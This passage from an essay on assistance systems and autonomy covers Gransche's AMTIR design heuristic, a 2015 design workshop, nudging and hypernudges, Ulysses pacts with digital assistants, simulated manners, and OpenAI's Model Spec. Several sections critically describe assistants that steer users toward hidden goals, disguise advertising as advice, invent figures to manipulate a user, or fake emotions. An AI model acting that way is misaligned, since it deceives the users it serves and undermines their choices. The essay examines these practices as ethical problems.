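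People can also trust an AI's advice without letting it change their decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some of the 572 participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, another participant acting as an adviser, or nobody. They rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but these differences were not statistically significant.

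This result is less informative about assistants that offer suggestions unprompted. Before the conversation, participants in both advice groups had to state how much they intended to give, so they had already formed a wish, the step that Gransche expects anticipation to interrupt. To test his claim, researchers would have to give people suggestions for months, each time before they had thought about what they wanted, and then see how well those people chose without them.

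## When does assistance leave people in charge of their own lives?

Designers cannot wait for such a study before deciding what an assistant should suggest, what it should explain and when it should refuse. Gransche helped write a list of questions to guide these decisions, the AMTIR heuristic, as part of the 2014 study with Hubig and others. The name abbreviates the German for "autonomy and control effects in human–technology interactions and relations".

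### The AMTIR questions

*Gestaltungsoptionen technischer Assistenzsysteme unter dem Blickwinkel der Nachhaltigkeit* (Gransche and Erdmann 2015), a working paper on design options for sustainable assistance systems, contains the full list of 16 dimensions. People who use the list first ask whether they are in a relation with the technology at all, which someone walking past a hidden camera may not know. They then ask what kind of relation it is, what effects it has and how its designers arranged it. Finally, they check whether their impression is correct or staged by the technology. In newer cars, for example, the brake pedal feels like a mechanical lever, but a complex system simulates the resistance under the driver's foot.

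The questions take different forms for users, developers and "governance". Governance here means the negotiation of limits among everyone who takes part in a technology or is affected by it, whether or not a government is involved.

| Dimension | User | Developer | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance | What can I expect the system to do? | What should users expect it to do, and what not? | How far may anyone deceive users about what it does? |
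| Stepping back | Can I pause to reconsider, or leave altogether? | Should users have as many ways out as possible, or as few? | Where do users need protection from dependence? |
| Staging | Does the system match what I believe about it? | Where should it deliberately put on a show? | Should users be able to change the show? |

A developer could give a bad answer to the question about stepping back. A note to the list even describes how developers might keep users from leaving, by rewarding them for staying and penalizing them for going. Any limit on such methods has to come from governance.

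How users take part also matters. Some can influence a process while it runs, and others get a finished result that they can only accept or reject as a whole. Someone whose assistant suggests five flats, with no say in how it searched, has less control than someone who can steer the search.

Gransche and Erdmann warn that nobody can give a relation a numerical value for autonomy, so the answers do not add up to a score. Their remarks on sustainability ratings suggest why. A middling average can come from middling values or from extremes that cancel out. An assistant that explained everything it did but was almost impossible to leave might get the same score as one that was mediocre in both respects. Without a score, however, two designers can agree on all 16 answers and still disagree about whether to sell the product.

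### What designers looked for in 2015

On 26 June 2015, Gransche and Erdmann, a colleague at the Fraunhofer institute, tried out the heuristic in a workshop with about a dozen people in Karlsruhe. The workshop was part of a publicly funded project on assistants for the home, shopping and transport. The participants came from Bosch, the 3D-printer company MakerBot, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, a designers' association and other institutions. Some designed products, some studied sustainability, and some ran "living labs", in which users and producers develop products together.

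In the morning the organisers presented the project and the heuristic. In the afternoon the participants wrote answers to four questions on coloured notes, pinned them up and discussed them. One question was which design aspects would matter to them if they had to develop a sustainable assistant.

The project team then picked out three dimensions as central. Users should be able to tell what the system does, foresee the consequences of using it, and see through its staging. The team also added the story that a design conveys about the relation between person and machine, which the heuristic lacked. The team's example was offering the most sustainable choice as the easiest and most intuitive one.

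If a shopping assistant recommends a washing powder as sustainable, shoppers need to know, at least once or on request, which data it used and how it weighed them. Otherwise, as Gransche and Erdmann point out, they can't tell the recommendation from disguised advertising. Too much information would be as useless as none, so participants suggested traffic-light colours as a compromise. Since shoppers can't check the data themselves and have to trust the developers, the assistant should present its recommendations with as little showmanship as possible.

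The team's selection omits the ability to step back. Gransche and Erdmann acknowledge that users might have prioritized it, but they had invited only developers, lab operators and researchers. One participant asked where the ordinary users were, and another thought the questions were far too difficult for them.

The selection therefore reflects what one group of professionals found useful in a day. The workshop also had a different aim from Gransche's original heuristic, which was meant to help balance assistance against autonomy. The workshop sought a balance between the benefit users feel and sustainability, a goal the project had fixed in advance. An assistant could do well on all the selected dimensions and still serve a goal its user had never accepted. Gransche's account of normative autonomy gives a reason to rank stepping back much higher, because people can't reject a goal if they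 have no way to stop pursuing it.

### Paternalism and the easiest choice

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. A nudge is a milder influence that makes people more likely to choose one option without forbidding the others, for instance by listing that option first. A nudge is paternalistic if its purpose is to benefit the person being nudged.

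In the 2015 paper, Gransche and Erdmann write of nudging and of an "educational-manipulative" influence, but they do not use the word "paternalism". The closest German verb, *bevormunden* (to treat someone as if they needed a guardian), appears in the minutes. One participant warned that users soon feel patronised when a product presses sustainability on them. Another speaker, identified only by a letter, asked "Ab wann bevormunde ich?" ("At what point am I patronising people?"), but the minutes contain no answer.

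Steering people towards sustainable choices need not be paternalistic, since much of the benefit goes to others. A government can ban an inefficient light bulb without claiming to know what is good for the buyer. But a hidden nudge is a problem even when the motive is good, because people who haven't noticed it can't campaign against it as they could against a ban.

Gransche and Erdmann are ambivalent about concealment in their 2015 paper. They write that if a society has decided one option is better but does not want to ban the other, an assistant could steer people without being fully transparent about it. Workshop participants were critical of this, and one designer wrote that making unsustainable decisions harder was problematic. Yet making the sustainable choice the easiest one can also steer people without full transparency, and Gransche and Erdmann expect design, marketing and advertising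 to tell the story together.

Gransche's later account of the cunning of systems gives a reason to be suspicious of this. In such cunning, someone pursues a hidden goal through an apparent one. Suppose a driver can reach her mother's house in 40 minutes, or in 46 minutes on less fuel, and the navigation assistant lists the slower route first. If the screen shows only "best route", she will probably assume it is the fastest and serve someone else's goal while believing she is pursuing her own. If it shows the six extra minutes and the fuel saved, with the other route one tap away, she can adopt the goal or reject it.

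In the Delft University of Technology white paper *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025), Pesch, van de Poel and colleagues count the ability to give reasons for one's choices as part of autonomy. The driver who saw only "best route" would give a false reason for her choice.

Some route has to be listed first, so designers cannot avoid influencing the choice. Journalists or regulators can at least inspect a default that is the same for everybody. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for a choice that a system keeps rearranging in response to feedback about the user. An assistant that does this might learn that the driver stops comparing routes after a long day, and show her the slower one then. Outsiders would find it very hard to discover this.

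Gransche's worry about lost practice remains even when labels are honest. A driver who accepts the first route every day seldom weighs time against fuel, however clear the display is. At the workshop, one developer's ideal was invisible technology that acts sustainably after a single decision at purchase, much like buying a BahnCard, the German railway's discount card. One of the researchers instead wanted an assistant to teach people sustainable habits that they would keep without it, so that they would eventually no longer need it.

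People who bought the invisible system would have openly accepted its goal, which is enough for normative autonomy. Only the assistant that teaches would also have them practise their own judgement, but a company that charges a monthly fee has little reason to build one.

### Ulysses pacts

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to disobey his orders until the ship has passed. A person who makes a Ulysses pact has others hold them to a decision they expect to be too weak to keep. In *A Ulysses pact with artificial systems*, Gransche (2019) considers machines that could take the crew's place.

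Suppose a woman tells her digital assistant on Sunday to block online shopping from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. for a month, and to ignore any request to lift the block during those hours. At 11 p.m. on Tuesday she asks it to lift the block, and it refuses. An observer who saw only Tuesday's conversation would think the assistant was patronising her.

Gransche asks whether such machines help people on "a path to virtue" or are a ruse "devised to drill predictable consumers", so it matters who profits. His account of normative autonomy also raises the question of who set the goal, and the AMTIR list that of who can end the arrangement. Combining these three questions into a test for pacts is an inference from his work.

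The woman set the goal herself. If the assistant had blocked the shops because her profile predicted that she would regret buying things, the block would have been paternalism, because it would not have enforced a decision of hers. Many real cases would fall in between, because companies will suggest pacts and users will click "yes". Gransche accepts borrowed goals as long as people make them their own, but one click is weak evidence that they have, and a second confirmation the next day would be better evidence.

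Whether she can end the pact is more complicated. A block she could lift at eleven at night would be useless, but one she could never lift would bind her permanently to what she decided on Sunday. The AMTIR question about stepping back distinguishes pausing to reconsider from leaving altogether, and a pact can treat the two differently at different times. Ulysses was tied up only until the ship had passed the Sirens, and the woman can likewise reasonably give up her way out at night if she has one every morning and the pact lapses after a month.

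The company may fairly charge for the service, since profit alone does not turn a pact into a ruse. But if the block exempts shops that pay the company, or if she has to pay a fee to lift it early, the company gains when her resolve fails.

Even a pact that passes all these tests conflicts with another part of Gransche's philosophy. Suppose the boiler breaks on Tuesday night and the woman wants to order a heater. She still thinks the rule is a good one, but she wants an exception tonight. Gransche, following Schmitt, treats the power to suspend a valid rule in a single case as a mark of autonomy, and holds that no robot has it. Ulysses' human crew could have untied him if the ship had caught fire, but the pact takes this judgement away from the woman and leaves it with a machine that, on Gransche's account, cannot make it.

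Developers could let the assistant make exceptions for good reasons, but a person who badly wants to shop will soon invent a reason, such as a broken boiler. The stricter the machine is, the more often it will refuse someone who has a real reason. Machine pacts are therefore much better suited to cases in which a wrong refusal does little harm, such as a night without shopping, than to controlling access to savings or medicine.

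The woman also gets no practice resisting temptation while the shops are closed to her. If the aim is virtue, the pact should loosen over time, perhaps moving from refusals to reminders and then ending.

Finally, a pact can respect a person's goal and still manipulate her. Pesch and colleagues describe a dispute over whether manipulation undermines autonomy. Some researchers argue that it leads people to pursue ends they have not chosen, or to act for reasons that are not really theirs, while Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock maintain that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. Whichever side is right, the assistant wrongs the woman if it strengthens her resolve with invented figures about her debts, even though the goal is hers, she can leave in the morning and nobody makes money from the lie. A pact therefore has to be honest as well.

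### Machines with simulated manners

Honesty is a particular problem for what Gransche calls "cultured technology", intelligent systems that show or simulate manners and follow customs. A voice assistant might answer a child only when she says "please", and sound hurt when she shouts. The assistant is not hurt, but the pretence may make her more polite. Gransche asks whether it would be right to educate or nudge people this way, which one could call "deception as a way to virtue", an idea he traces to Immanuel Kant.

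In his *Anthropology* of 1798, Kant argued that people who put on good manners gradually acquire the virtues they imitate, and that they deceive nobody, because everyone knows how seriously to take politeness. With the voice assistant, however, the machine pretends while the child is supposed to improve, and she may well be deceived into believing that she has hurt its feelings.

Gransche and Erdmann say that staging can also be the whole purpose of a device. Their example is Paro, a robotic seal used in dementia care, which works by seeming to respond emotionally. A speaker at the workshop considered staging a problem only when someone deliberately deceives the user. But acceptable staging is hard to distinguish from deception in Paro's case, because Paro may work best for the patients who are least able to see through it. The distinction is easier to make with manners, because a child who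 knows that "please" is simply the rule of the game can acquire the habit without believing anything false.

Gransche also asks what would happen if such machines became common. People usually assume that customs and shared standards, which Hegel called the "objective spirit", change over history without anyone designing them. Companies with devices in millions of homes might be able to change them on purpose. Michelfelder hoped that users would learn patience from Alexa's mistakes, but in this case manufacturers would decide what users learned.

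Parents, teachers and neighbours also shape manners, but they disagree with one another, whereas a software update could change what counts as rude in every household on the same day. Under the AMTIR heuristic, this would be a matter for governance, and so for the people who have to live with the result. Gransche and Erdmann recommend living labs as a way to involve users, but a few dozen volunteers could hardly decide on manners for a whole country.

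### Comparison with OpenAI's Model Spec

Some AI companies, including OpenAI in its Model Spec, now publish rules on how their models should treat users' wishes. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

OpenAI organises the new version of its Model Spec around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company takes this to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Gransche fears that people will lose much the same abilities.

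OpenAI also addresses paternalism by name. In a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, it warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". When a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it. But it should not act as if the user had already changed their mind just because it predicts they will.

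This rule answers Gransche's objection to systems that act on a forecast instead of a person's decision. A model that followed it while running Mr Smith's house would not ignore the doorbell just because he usually naps at that hour. The rule helps less with the shopping block, because the woman made both the Sunday and the Tuesday decision herself.

It also leaves Gransche's worry about how wishes form unresolved. The person with the angry email already has a wish of their own to reflect on, but someone who receives finished work from one of OpenAI's dots before thinking to ask for it may not.

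The new Spec has several pages on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. Mowshowitz summarises part of this guidance as working the information in "silently or naturally" when possible. That makes conversation smoother, but it will be harder for users to tell which part of their past led to a suggestion. The 2015 paper's idea of explanations on request would help if the model can give accurate ones.

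OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers build applications within them, and users direct the model within both. In March 2026 OpenAI defended this chain of command by appealing to human autonomy. It argued that training models to choose which instructions to obey, based on the company's own view of what is good for society, would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. This is a good reason not to build machines that educate their users uninvited. But OpenAI still writes the boundaries and the defaults, so in AMTIR terms a developer is doing much of the governing. Rules for a model's conduct also can't determine who earns money when it recommends a shop, and Gransche would want to know that about any possible ruse.

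Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples for offering little guidance on difficult cases, because several considerations favour the same answer. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and is exploring other training methods. For now, the Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of how its assistants treat people.
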